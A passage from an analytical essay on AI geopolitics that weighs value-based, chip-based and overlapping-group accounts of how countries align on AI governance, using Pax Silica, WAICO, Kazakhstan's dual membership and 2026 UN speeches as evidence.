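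The two-camp account claims more than the three-model account. Countries can share a model without consulting each other, but a democratic front has to act together, which would make it a bloc in the full sense. Bradford herself doubts that it can do so. Its membership is unclear, since India and Brazil hold elections but often break liberal norms, and excluding them might push them towards China. Poland and Hungary had weakened their own democratic institutions while inside the EU. Many of the "swing states" that both sides court have strong economic reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing. China is the largest trading partner of almost twice as many countries as the United States is, and the democracies had offered no alternative to the Digital Silk Road.

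Washington's emphasis has since changed. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI policy that stressed deregulation and technological supremacy, and a few days later China called for international cooperation and shared standards. The Loop's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* interprets the two positions as "fundamentally different visions of global order". That may be so, but its contrast between acting alone and acting with others under state direction differs from Biden's contrast between free and unfree countries.

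### What governments tell themselves about AI

Two academic studies from 2026 look for national values in the stories that governments tell about AI. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) analyses 81 official documents from the United States, China and the EU, including national strategies, white papers and policy reports published between 2016 and mid-2023. It treats each power's documents as a story with a setting, protagonists and a plot.

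An earlier working paper from the same project, Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann's *Narratives of "Tech Wars"* (2023), describes the coding method. All three researchers read one document from each power, compared their results, revised their categories and repeated the exercise before coding the rest. For the setting, they noted whether a text presented world politics as confrontational, competitive or cooperative, and whether it treated AI mainly as an economic and social matter or as a security matter. Documents seldom named the other powers, so the researchers also coded vaguer words such as "competitors" and inferred from the context who was meant. Some of the rivalry they report therefore depends on that inference.

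| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Competitive, often confrontational | Mostly competitive | Fiercely competitive, with more room for cooperation |
| The other two powers | China is the main rival; Europe is like-minded but difficult because of its rules | The United States is the leader to overtake; the EU is a regulator and a possible market | The United States is both partner and competitor; China is a "systemic rival" |
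| Plot | Stay ahead and keep military superiority | Become a global AI superpower by 2030 | Be one leader among several, known for trustworthy AI |

According to Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues, these stories make cooperation harder in some areas than in others. The risk of confrontation is greatest over hardware, data and computing power, especially between the United States and China. It is lower in research, where each side depends on the other. On norms and standards, the powers compete and try to isolate one another, but they also cooperate to some extent. The researchers suspect that status is part of the reason. A government that wants the world to see it as the leader may resist a compromise even if it would lose little money or security by accepting.

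The other study, *How national narratives drive AI policy* by Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), appeared in the MIT Science Policy Review in August. It uses case studies to compare the same three powers in pairs, and defines a national narrative as a collective story, rooted in history, about who a people are and what their government should do about technology. These narratives shape what each side regards as a benefit or a harm. For instance, an American negotiator who thinks of AI as a race might see a proposed delay for safety testing as helping China, while a European might see it as ordinary consumer protection. Yang and colleagues argue that such disputes begin between two powers and then block agreement in larger forums. They would like policymakers to learn each other's narratives, but recommend a more practical step, which is to cooperate on narrow technical problems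 that everyone needs to solve.

Both studies make it plausible that governments talk past each other, but they don't establish whether the stories governments tell about AI cause their policies. A government might fund chip factories because it believes in an AI race, or it might talk about a race because it has already decided to fund the factories. Its strategy would read much the same either way.

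It is also hard to say which narrative is the national one. In *Real AI gap between China and the West isn't chips or models*, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts a centralised Chinese effort with a Western habit of treating AI as a safety risk. Yet in the documents that Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues studied, the American narrative was about winning a race. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes both narratives as American. One camp wants to slow AI down and act with other countries, the other wants to beat China, and their policies conflict directly. When a country has two such narratives, elections and lobbying may explain which one prevails better than national identity does.

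### Do the labels fit?

Bradford's labels describe different kinds of thing. A market is a way of organising an economy, a right is a limit on what others may do to a person, and the state is an organisation. Each of these powers has all three.

In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, a review of her book and two others, Huq (2025) concludes that the ideas of market-driven and rights-driven regulation are too "baggy" to explain much, and gives examples from the United States, the EU and China. The supposedly market-led United States authorised about $39 billion in 2022 to support chip manufacturing. The EU grew out of treaties from the 1950s that created a common market and contained nothing about individual rights. Five years after the GDPR took effect, national authorities had not yet decided about 85% of the complaints filed under it. China has a strict privacy law, partly in response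 to public anger about the abuse of personal data.

In a 2023 interview with Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy*, Bradford replies that no model exists in a pure form. When goals conflict, she says, Americans generally lean towards markets, China towards the state and the EU towards citizens' rights. This is more believable than a claim about pure types, but as Huq points out, it is also harder to test, because Bradford can concede any counterexample and still maintain that the general tendency holds. One fair test would be to choose a set of conflicts, such as every dispute in which a security agency wanted access to personal data, before counting which side won in each place.

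Huq accepts one of the three labels, the one for China, which he argues is set apart by its use of censorship and surveillance on a whole population for political control. He thinks American and European privacy law differ in emphasis. If he is right about both, the three models look more like two, which helps the democracy–autocracy account, but Huq does not draw that conclusion. He attributes the conflict between the United States and China to the interests of a dominant power and a rising one, and notes that states with different values need not come into conflict. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, goes further and finds that the main jurisdictions pursue broadly the same policy objectives.

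### New leaders and quarrelling allies

In 2023 Bradford thought it "plausible" that the United States would move closer to the EU through a series of new laws, though she expected lobbying and deadlock in Congress to get in the way. Instead, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Her defenders could fairly reply that the revocation returned the country to its market-led norm after a brief departure.

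This view doesn't explain later events well. In June 2026 Washington temporarily put export controls on the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American company. Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine?* that this shocked Europe. A government that trusts markets would not normally stop its own companies from selling to friendly countries. Bradford had noticed the tendency early, writing that the United States was copying parts of the Chinese model with its subsidies, export limits and threats against TikTok. This means that one of her three powers already no longer fully fit its category when her book came out.

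China's policy has shifted too. After years of letting its technology companies grow, Beijing used its antitrust laws against giants such as Alibaba and Tencent. Bradford regards this as the same pursuit of state control by new means. But De Roucy-Rochegonde, following the researcher Matt Sheehan, reports that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers did much to shape China's AI rules. The legal scholar Wenlong Li, cited in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, argues that the three types don't capture how complicated each system is internally or how quickly it changes. According to Spill's *How Countries Write Their AI Futures*, the United States' place on a map of AI policies would depend on whether it was based on a strategy from 2025 or legislative proposals from March 2026.

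Disagreements among democracies are a more serious problem for the two-camp account. The export controls are one example. Another is the American procurement memo that lets agencies ask whether a company changed its model to satisfy foreign rules. A third is the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a declaration that China signed. Bradford answers that fear of China will override such quarrels, and she can point to the forums that governments choose. Research from the University of Turku finds that the United States and the EU often work together in the G7 and the OECD, while China prefers the United Nations, where it promotes help for developing countries through a "Group of Friends". This pattern roughly follows political systems, but the democracies give up little by working together in the G7, because its texts let each member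 carry out the principles in its own way.

### What should happen if values make the blocs

If values divide countries into blocs, governments with similar political systems should write similar rules, above all on surveillance, political speech and citizens' rights against the state. The blocs should differ less on technical matters such as testing medical devices. Autocracies should be willing to sign a vague text about human values but reluctant to sign one that mentions elections or a free press.

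If values divide countries into blocs, democracies should vote with each other more often than with autocracies, even after accounting for wealth and for dependence on American or Chinese technology. A country's position should change little when a new party takes power, but a lot when a democracy becomes a dictatorship. If a country changes sides when it changes its chip supplier, that would favour the rival theory of techno-blocs, which are coalitions of states and firms that control the key inputs to AI.

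If values divide countries into blocs, democracies should share safety tests, research and access to advanced models with each other on better terms than they offer outsiders, even when this costs them money. The June 2026 export controls count against this prediction, although they were temporary.

The United States and the EU should often disagree over regulation if the three-model account is right, but stand together against China if the two-camp account is right. Either outcome would therefore seem to confirm the view that values matter, unless its proponents say beforehand which account they are relying on.

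## The view that chips and power make the blocs

According to one theory, governments group around whoever controls the few scarce inputs that advanced AI depends on, mainly the best chips, the computing power of large data centres and the most capable models. It matters little, on this view, whether they interpret principles such as fairness in the same way. In November 2026 Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), two monarchies without political parties, signed a declaration with the United States and seven other countries on protecting AI supply chains. A rival theory that sorts countries by political values has trouble explaining this.

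### From a few companies to techno-blocs

Stephen Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* (2025), an essay in the journal *International Organization*, gives the fullest version of the theory. Weymouth, who teaches at Georgetown University, starts with the market power of a few companies. Nvidia supplies 92% of the graphics processors in data centres, according to figures he cites. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, accounts for 65% of the output of foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A few more companies dominate cloud computing and the development of the leading models.

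These companies can also set rules. Most AI developers work with CUDA, Nvidia's own programming interface, so moving to another supplier means changing software as well as chips. OpenAI decides who may use its most advanced systems and on what terms. Weymouth calls this "infrastructural power". He calls the companies "digital warlords" because governments can bargain with or try to contain them but can't fully control them.

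He then argues that trade law can't solve the problem. Governments designed World Trade Organization rules to restrain each other, so the rules do little to stop a company from refusing to sell or rewriting its licence. The rules also treat goods and services separately, although a humanoid robot that runs on a language model is both. Even governments face few limits in this area, because most export controls on chips either fall outside the rules or qualify for a national security exception.

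Governments therefore act for themselves. Sometimes they act alone, by restricting exports, banning foreign platforms, taxing digital services or requiring companies to store data at home. But no country has all the chips, energy, talent and money it needs, so governments also form techno-blocs, in which states and companies exchange these inputs and keep others out. In 2025, for example, the UAE agreed to adopt American security standards, help pay for infrastructure and supply cheap energy in return for Nvidia's chips. American cloud providers and the Emirati company G42 are to run a large computing campus in Abu Dhabi. The companies are parties to the arrangement, which in Weymouth's view distinguishes a techno-bloc from an ordinary alliance.

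Weymouth puts the United States and China in the same category, "AI mercantilism", because both build up their own supply of key inputs and deny them to rivals, whereas Bradford contrasts them as market-driven and state-driven. The United States restricts chips and cloud services, while China has mostly restricted raw materials. China also builds infrastructure abroad, and Weymouth cites a study that found 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. The EU has few dominant AI companies, so it makes access to its market conditional on compliance with its laws.

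Weymouth adds that a state may belong to several techno-blocs at once, perhaps one for computing power and another for energy or regulation. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. He defines techno-blocs partly by their exclusion of outsiders, yet a country that belongs to two rival groups is excluded from neither. The definition still works if exclusion means that outsiders can't get a particular input, such as the best chips. Unlike members of blocs in the usual sense, members of a techno-bloc needn't resemble one another. They often join because one has energy and another has chips.

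### Pax Silica and WAICO

Weymouth's essay appeared shortly before the two groups that now look most like techno-blocs, so he couldn't have fitted his theory to them. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts the UAE and the Netherlands among the countries that formed it, although the UAE signed its declaration only in January 2026 and the Netherlands in June. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), ten members joined at the June summit, bringing the total to 24. The new members were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU itself. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. At the same summit, the United States and 34 others signed a looser statement supporting a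 pro-growth approach to AI.

China's Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies later that year. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Washington, December 2025 | Shanghai, July 2026 |
| Size | 24 signatories after the June 2026 summit | 29 founding countries |
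| Form | Non-binding declaration | Intergovernmental organisation |
| Stated aim | Secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure | Deepen cooperation on AI innovation and widen access |
| Main attraction | Joint investment, technology partnerships, faster shipping | A say in AI standards, ties to Chinese developers |
| Stance on the rival group | "Substantive" participation in it is incompatible with trust | Beijing presents the organisation as open and inclusive |

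Pax Silica's principles are mostly economic. The signatories recall President Trump's call for alliances that "secure the foundations of free enterprise", according to the text reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The *Pax Silica Declaration* also claims that "trustworthy systems are essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". Trustworthiness, which covers human rights and fairness in the OECD's work, appears here as a condition of economic security.

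Members take on no legal obligations, but the US government wants them to join common projects and coordinate their export controls, according to a Reuters article published by TechCentral in August 2026. In return, they get access to shared investment opportunities. The National (2026) describes a planned shipping platform that would give trusted partners pre-approved, faster processing for technology goods.

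Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, advanced AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The text covers economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised technology transfers, all of which Washington accuses China of, but it does not mention China.

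Nobody has settled how to pay for all this. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The shipping platform is to begin in Panama with up to $50 million from the State Department, yet the public notice put the programme's estimated total funding at $0, a discrepancy that may be clerical. The platform would be the clearest case of members treating outsiders differently, since a trusted company's cargo would clear customs faster than a rival's. In mid-November there was no public evidence that it was running.

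It is less clear what WAICO's members have promised, a question that The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) raised in August. Xi used the launch to promote China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But countries can download them without joining WAICO, so the models can't hold a techno-bloc together. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, and if it exempted WAICO's members, the organisation would start to fit Weymouth's definition.

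### How Washington and Beijing describe the two groups

American officials describe Pax Silica as a defence against dependence on rivals. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that American security is "inseparable from our technological edge". When India signed in February 2026, he rejected "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). In their view, China has shown that it will cut off supplies to get its way, and countries that share the risk are right to build alternatives together.

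Beijing says the Americans are splitting a shared technology for their own advantage. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that China's Foreign Ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI a common asset of humanity and objecting to ideological lines and exclusive blocs. The article argues that AI relies on programmers, factories and customers in many countries, so excluding China would raise costs for everyone. China's embassy in Washington has said "AI should not be owned by major countries".

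Each account leaves out what its own government does. China used its near-monopolies over critical minerals to retaliate during the recent tariff war, and the United States controls exports of chips on which other countries depend. In ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the two governments differ in tone because Washington already has a strong network of allies, while Beijing has to attract third countries to build one. A government in Beijing's position would talk about openness whatever its values were.

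### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, was in Shanghai for the signing of WAICO's founding agreement. Kazakhstan is the only country to have joined both, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*.

The country produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, more than any other country except Canada. It also mines or refines copper, titanium and other metals that electronics makers need. It makes no advanced chips, so its main value to Pax Silica is its fuel and minerals.

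The United States and China have both invested in Kazakhstan. Early in 2026 its government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley", and local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Kazakhstan's software also comes from both countries. It launched its national language model in partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI, and its teachers use generative AI under licences from OpenAI. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* concludes that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Kazakhstan also has a long-standing policy of working with every large power at once.

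In August Reuters revealed a draft US State Department letter to the signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity. The letter said that a country could not combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The department would not comment on the leak, but by late October it had said publicly that countries could not be trusted partners "while substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision". The word "substantively" may allow Kazakhstan to keep its seat in WAICO if it does very little there.

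The threat seems to have had little effect so far. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) reports that the department had still not sent the letter by 9 November, and that the Kazakh government had said nothing in public and continued to work with both sides. That same day, American executives discussed AI infrastructure and critical minerals with Kazakh representatives in Washington. They met at a summit of the G20's business group, where Kazakhstan had the largest foreign delegation, according to The Times of Central Asia's *U.S.-Kazakh Partnership* page.

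Kazakhstan was not among the ten signatories in San Francisco, but this is weak evidence that it was being punished, because none of the other members that joined in June signed that day either. Some of them may have signed later. A machine-written news item, 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), listed Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission as likely to sign within the week.

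Kazakhstan gets attention from both powers because it controls something they need, as Weymouth would expect. The case offers less support for the part of his theory about exclusion, because nobody has yet excluded Kazakhstan from anything. American reactors need its uranium whether or not it belongs to Pax Silica, so expelling it would also carry risks for Washington. Still, five months is a short time, and Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, calls the country's position "very precarious".

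### Do the members share a political system?

Pax Silica's membership suggests that shared democratic values are not the main basis for joining. Most members are democracies, but Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan are not, and political scientists disagree about Singapore and El Salvador. Israel and Qatar, which have no formal diplomatic relations, joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*.

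Helberg describes the group as a coalition of "capable partners", which refers to what members can do rather than how they govern themselves. But his language varies with the audience. At India's signing, he also spoke of promoting open, democratic innovation ecosystems, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). Two Gulf monarchies had already joined the same declaration, so being a democracy can't have been a condition of entry.

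The large share of democracies does not prove much either, because democracies happen to hold most of the scarce inputs. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, much of the other equipment comes from Japan, and the leading chip factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. A club that chose its members purely for their chip industries would still be mostly democracies. Weymouth concedes the reverse problem, that many techno-blocs form among existing allies.

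Countries for which the two theories make different predictions are a better test. The three clear autocracies in Pax Silica all bring something scarce, as Weymouth's theory predicts. The Gulf states bring money and energy, and Kazakhstan brings uranium and metals. Panama also fits because of its canal and ports. El Salvador fits less well, since it has no obvious role in making chips or running large data centres. Its president is on good terms with Trump, so diplomatic friendship may explain its membership better than either theory.

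The EU's signature on the Pax Silica Declaration is further evidence that members needn't agree on how to regulate AI. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) lists secure silicon supply chains, coordination among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business as the reasons for signing. The EU and Washington both signed despite very different readings of transparency and safety. The EU did not give up its AI Act to join, and Washington did not ask its suppliers to follow that Act.

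The test is harder to run on WAICO's side. Russia and Pakistan have different political systems, and Pakistan also relied on Chinese loans and equipment long before WAICO existed. When an autocracy that already buys from China joins, we can't tell which theory is right. A better test would be a wealthy autocracy that uses American chips and turned down WAICO, or a democracy that uses Chinese networks and joined it.

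### Chips stop at borders, but models don't

The economist Alicia García-Herrero raises a serious difficulty for this view. She argues that governments can fence off hardware, but that software crosses borders too easily for a clean break (García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*). Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but once a company has released an open-weight model, people anywhere can copy it and the company can't recall it. Some of the abilities of closed models also spread through distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers.

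Chinese open models already cross bloc lines on a large scale. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, put the Chinese share of downloads at 41% in August 2026. Many of those downloads must come from outside any Chinese sphere of influence. A member of Pax Silica can fill a data centre with Nvidia chips and run a Chinese model on them without needing approval from Nvidia or the Chinese developer.

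Defenders of the chip-based view reply that the most capable models are not open, so their owners can still withhold them. Washington briefly withheld Anthropic's in June 2026, and Beijing is considering something similar. They add that a downloaded model also needs hardware. One person can run a small model on a laptop, but a government that wants to serve millions of citizens needs a data centre, and advanced chips have few suppliers. Finally, infrastructure is hard to replace. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* also argues that countries that build on American chips, clouds and models face switching costs for decades.

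The argument about hardware is the strongest of these, because it holds even if every model is free. The argument about withholding models is weaker, because the June restrictions applied to foreigners generally, whether or not their countries were members, and even to allies that Washington was asking to join Pax Silica. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* criticizes the policy because it "brands allies as adversaries". Cutting off allies along with rivals gives the allies a reason to find another supplier, and open models make that easier.

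Chips and cloud contracts tie countries to a supplier much more than models do. Kazakhstan built its language model with a Chinese company while negotiating for American hardware, so working with China on the model did not commit it to Chinese hardware. Blocs based on chips are therefore plausible, but they would probably leave a large part of AI outside their control.

### What this view predicts

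The view makes its most useful predictions about countries whose suppliers are in a different bloc from the one their politics would favor. A democracy that depends on Chinese equipment should side with China more often than its political system would suggest, and an autocracy with American chips should do so less often. Changing suppliers should affect a country's alignment more than changing governments. Countries that control a supply bottleneck should also get better terms than countries with equally good democratic records that don't control one.

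If chips and power make the blocs, we would expect countries to restrict rivals' access most tightly to scarce physical inputs such as advanced chips and processed minerals. The restrictions would appear in export licences, investment contracts and customs procedures, even while governments kept signing broad statements of principle with their rivals. Signing such a statement doesn't give a rival access to chips, so a techno-bloc has no strong reason to forbid it. Members could also keep different laws on privacy or political speech, provided they protected each other's technology.

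If Weymouth is right, companies will help run the blocs, because they control the inputs. In an early sign of this, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety rules at the White House in September 2026. Alekeyev describes these rules, the Washington Model, as the normative side of Pax Silica. A purely intergovernmental bloc that could ignore Nvidia's wishes would be evidence against Weymouth's view.

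Kazakhstan will test how firm the blocs are. If Washington makes it choose and it gives up one of its two memberships, the case for rival, exclusive blocs becomes much stronger. If it keeps both and still receives advanced American chips, only the looser version of the theory survives, in which techno-blocs overlap. That version is close to saying there are no firm blocs.

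## The view that countries form overlapping groups

India helped found BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. It also works on technology with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad partnership, and it signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026. It didn't have to leave any of these groups to join another. Some scholars think most countries resemble India in this respect. They accept that groups such as Pax Silica exist, but doubt that we can learn much about a country's other partners from one membership.

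### Influence that runs up and sideways

The political scientist Amitav Acharya calls this kind of world "multiplex", after the cinemas where visitors can choose between films, stalls and video games. Singh, Dua and Shehu apply the idea to AI in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*. In a multiplex world, some countries still lead, but "the rest are not followers". Smaller states, companies, campaigners and international bodies all have some power, and they don't share a single view of the world. The paper contrasts this with a hierarchy, in which a few great powers set the terms by force, money or persuasion and other countries adjust.

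Influence can run downwards, as when the EU asked its members in 2019 to draft AI strategies. It can also run sideways between countries that are not great powers. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) reports that South Korea helped Peru develop its AI strategy. Influence can run upwards too. Singh and colleagues cite two services that began in Kenya and now use machine learning: M-Pesa, which lets people send money by phone, and Ushahidi, which collects reports from the public. They argue that these services changed how people think about payments and public participation. But M-Pesa succeeded long before it used AI, so this is better evidence that products travel upwards than that rules do.

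A country can also share different priorities with different partners. Singh and colleagues compare AI policy to a set menu from which each government picks its own combination. In their analysis of national strategies, South Korea shares themes with both Japan and several developing countries. A government could at the same time copy European privacy law because its exporters need it, follow Singapore's advice on testing, and buy Chinese cameras.

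The theory is hard to refute because Singh and colleagues say that hierarchy and multiplexity exist side by side. It is therefore consistent both with a great power getting its way and with a small country resisting. The theory would be more useful with an account of which countries can act independently, and why.

### How swing states keep their options open

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) examines "technological swing states", which have real technical and political weight but can't force rules on others. Tran notes that even engineers with full access to a large AI model often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, and that their tools can produce contradictory explanations. Governments therefore rely on certificates, audits and paperwork to decide which systems to trust. The United States and China can't easily verify each other's claims, so a third country that deals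 with both can gain influence by offering procedures that both might accept.

South Korea hedges by keeping ties with both the United States and China and postponing choices that would be hard to reverse. It is an American ally, yet more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. American export controls in 2022 and 2023 threatened the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. The South Korean government negotiated waivers that let the companies keep bringing American equipment into those factories without a separate licence each time. This gave the companies time to plan investments worth billions of dollars before committing to them.

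Singapore sides with different powers on different issues, a strategy that Tran calls "selective alignment". In 2019 it published its Model AI Governance Framework, a guide for organisations that use AI. Tran credits Singapore with linking the OECD's principles, international technical standards and Southeast Asian data rules, and reports that industry groups have adopted the framework as a template. Singapore can also change partners more easily than South Korea, because rules and software are simpler to replace than chip factories. Still, industry's use of the framework is much weaker evidence that countries form overlapping groups than an American or Chinese regulator accepting a Singaporean audit would be.

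India acts as a go-between on norms. As G20 president in 2023, it used its control of the agenda to shift the discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion. Tran reports that negotiators later adopted this language. India was probably not solely responsible, since Indonesia held the presidency before it and Brazil and South Africa after it, and all three had reasons to want the same shift.

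Tran doesn't claim that the three governments planned these strategies, and acknowledges that three cases are only a start. Events since January 2026 support the paper only in part. South Korea, Singapore and India all belong to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. None of them has joined WAICO, and Kazakhstan is the only Pax Silica member that has. All three swing states have therefore moved towards the American side on the supply of chips and minerals, although they remain free to work with China on other things.

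### Different rules for the same problems

In a report from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Turobov and colleagues look at regions rather than single countries. They collected 327 official documents from 2015 to 2024 by four bodies: the African Union, the G20, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes both the United States and China. The researchers used a language model for a first sort of the documents by theme, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. Ten themes, including education, jobs, climate and gender equality, came up at least eight times in each body's documents.

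The researchers conclude that the four bodies agree on which problems to solve but choose different tools. They call the result "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can serve the same purpose, and the overall approach "pragmatic pluralism".

| Body | Documents | To reduce bias | To make AI transparent | On data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEC | 72 | Supervised trials of new systems and rules | Policymakers weigh when AI should inform decisions | Let it flow across borders |
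| ASEAN | 85 | Safeguards when organisations start using a system | Tell people when AI is involved in a decision | Build models for local languages and cultures |
| African Union | 99 | Narrow gaps in income, gender and location | Make AI fit African culture and aspirations | Keep it under national control |
| G20 | 71 | Train systems on varied data | Follow the shared AI principles | Let it flow across borders |

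This describes well how governments choose their tools, but it doesn't establish that the tools work equally well. Turobov and colleagues infer similar outcomes from policy documents. Checking that inference would require data on outcomes, such as how often banks in two regions wrongly refuse loans to women. Some of the equivalences also look doubtful. An AI system can fit a country's culture even if nobody can explain its decisions, so the African Union's approach to transparency may serve a different purpose from ASEAN's. Agreement on themes as broad as "digital transformation" resembles the shared texts' agreement on principles, where the wording hides many differences.

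The documents are better evidence about diplomacy. In 2024 ASEAN agreed to work with the United States on compatible AI rules. It "noted" two Chinese proposals on AI without endorsing them, and it supported joint work with India on skills and infrastructure. ASEAN's wording on rules was most favorable to the United States, but it did not reject cooperation with any of the three countries.

Data policy divides the four bodies more sharply than anything else Turobov and colleagues examine. The African Union and ASEAN worry that foreign companies will take their people's data, train models on it and sell the results back to them. APEC and the G20 want data to move freely because their members include the economies whose companies profit from it. But the two sides share members. Indonesia belongs to ASEAN, APEC and the G20, so it has endorsed both positions. An advocate of overlapping groups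 would call this normal, because Indonesia has an interest in protecting some data and trading other data, while a sceptic would say Indonesia isn't committed to either position.

### Non-Western governments at the UN

According to Bangladesh's foreign minister, 128 delegations raised AI at the United Nations in September 2026, up from five in 2022 (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by eleven governments, and they are difficult to sort into camps.

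Türkiye and the United States are both members of NATO, but they disagreed sharply about international AI rules at the UN General Assembly. Türkiye wanted binding law. *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (Haberler, 2026) reports that President Erdoğan said a common legal framework for AI was long overdue and called for faster work on an international AI convention. On the same day, President Trump told the assembly that his country "totally rejects" global control of AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026).

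Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took a more complicated position at a Security Council session in the same week. Several governments and company leaders wanted to slow down work on the most powerful models at the time. Finland and Norway, for example, had just launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Dar took the idea seriously, and said his first priority was to keep human judgement and control at every stage of AI development. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions hold back the rest, the gap between them will grow, and a safety policy will become a way to exclude others. He concluded that decisions about AI's risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals" and should go through UN forums open to every state.

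Dar was not a neutral speaker. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that in the same speech he praised WAICO, which Pakistan helped to found. His complaint about gatekeeping also suits China, which objects to American export controls. His argument could still be right, and governments outside WAICO could make it too.

Other developing countries wanted less control, and the leaders of Nigeria and Argentina sounded closer to Trump than to Erdoğan. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" and listed what AI could do for hospitals, schools and farms. President Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents.

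India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and use them in line with its own goals. President Macron of France similarly said that every region should have its own computing power and language models. Japan and South Korea, two American allies in Pax Silica, also chose different themes. Japan's prime minister pointed to the Hiroshima process, which her country had launched, while South Korea's president proposed a "Global AI Hub" so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits of AI.

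Speeches commit governments to little. Jahangir and Hendrix also chose only eleven of the more than one hundred governments that mentioned AI, so the statements don't show how common each position is. They do make it hard to argue that countries outside the West adopt their positions on AI from the United States, China or the European Union.

### Does access divide countries more than principles do?

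Many of the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix quote are about who gets to use AI and who makes the rules. None of them rejects transparency, fairness or human oversight. The prime ministers of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo warned in almost the same words that the digital divide could become an AI divide. The Congolese foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries can't be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every state should have a chance to shape the rules, since AI will affect them all. These countries have very different political systems, so values can't easily explain their shared complaint.

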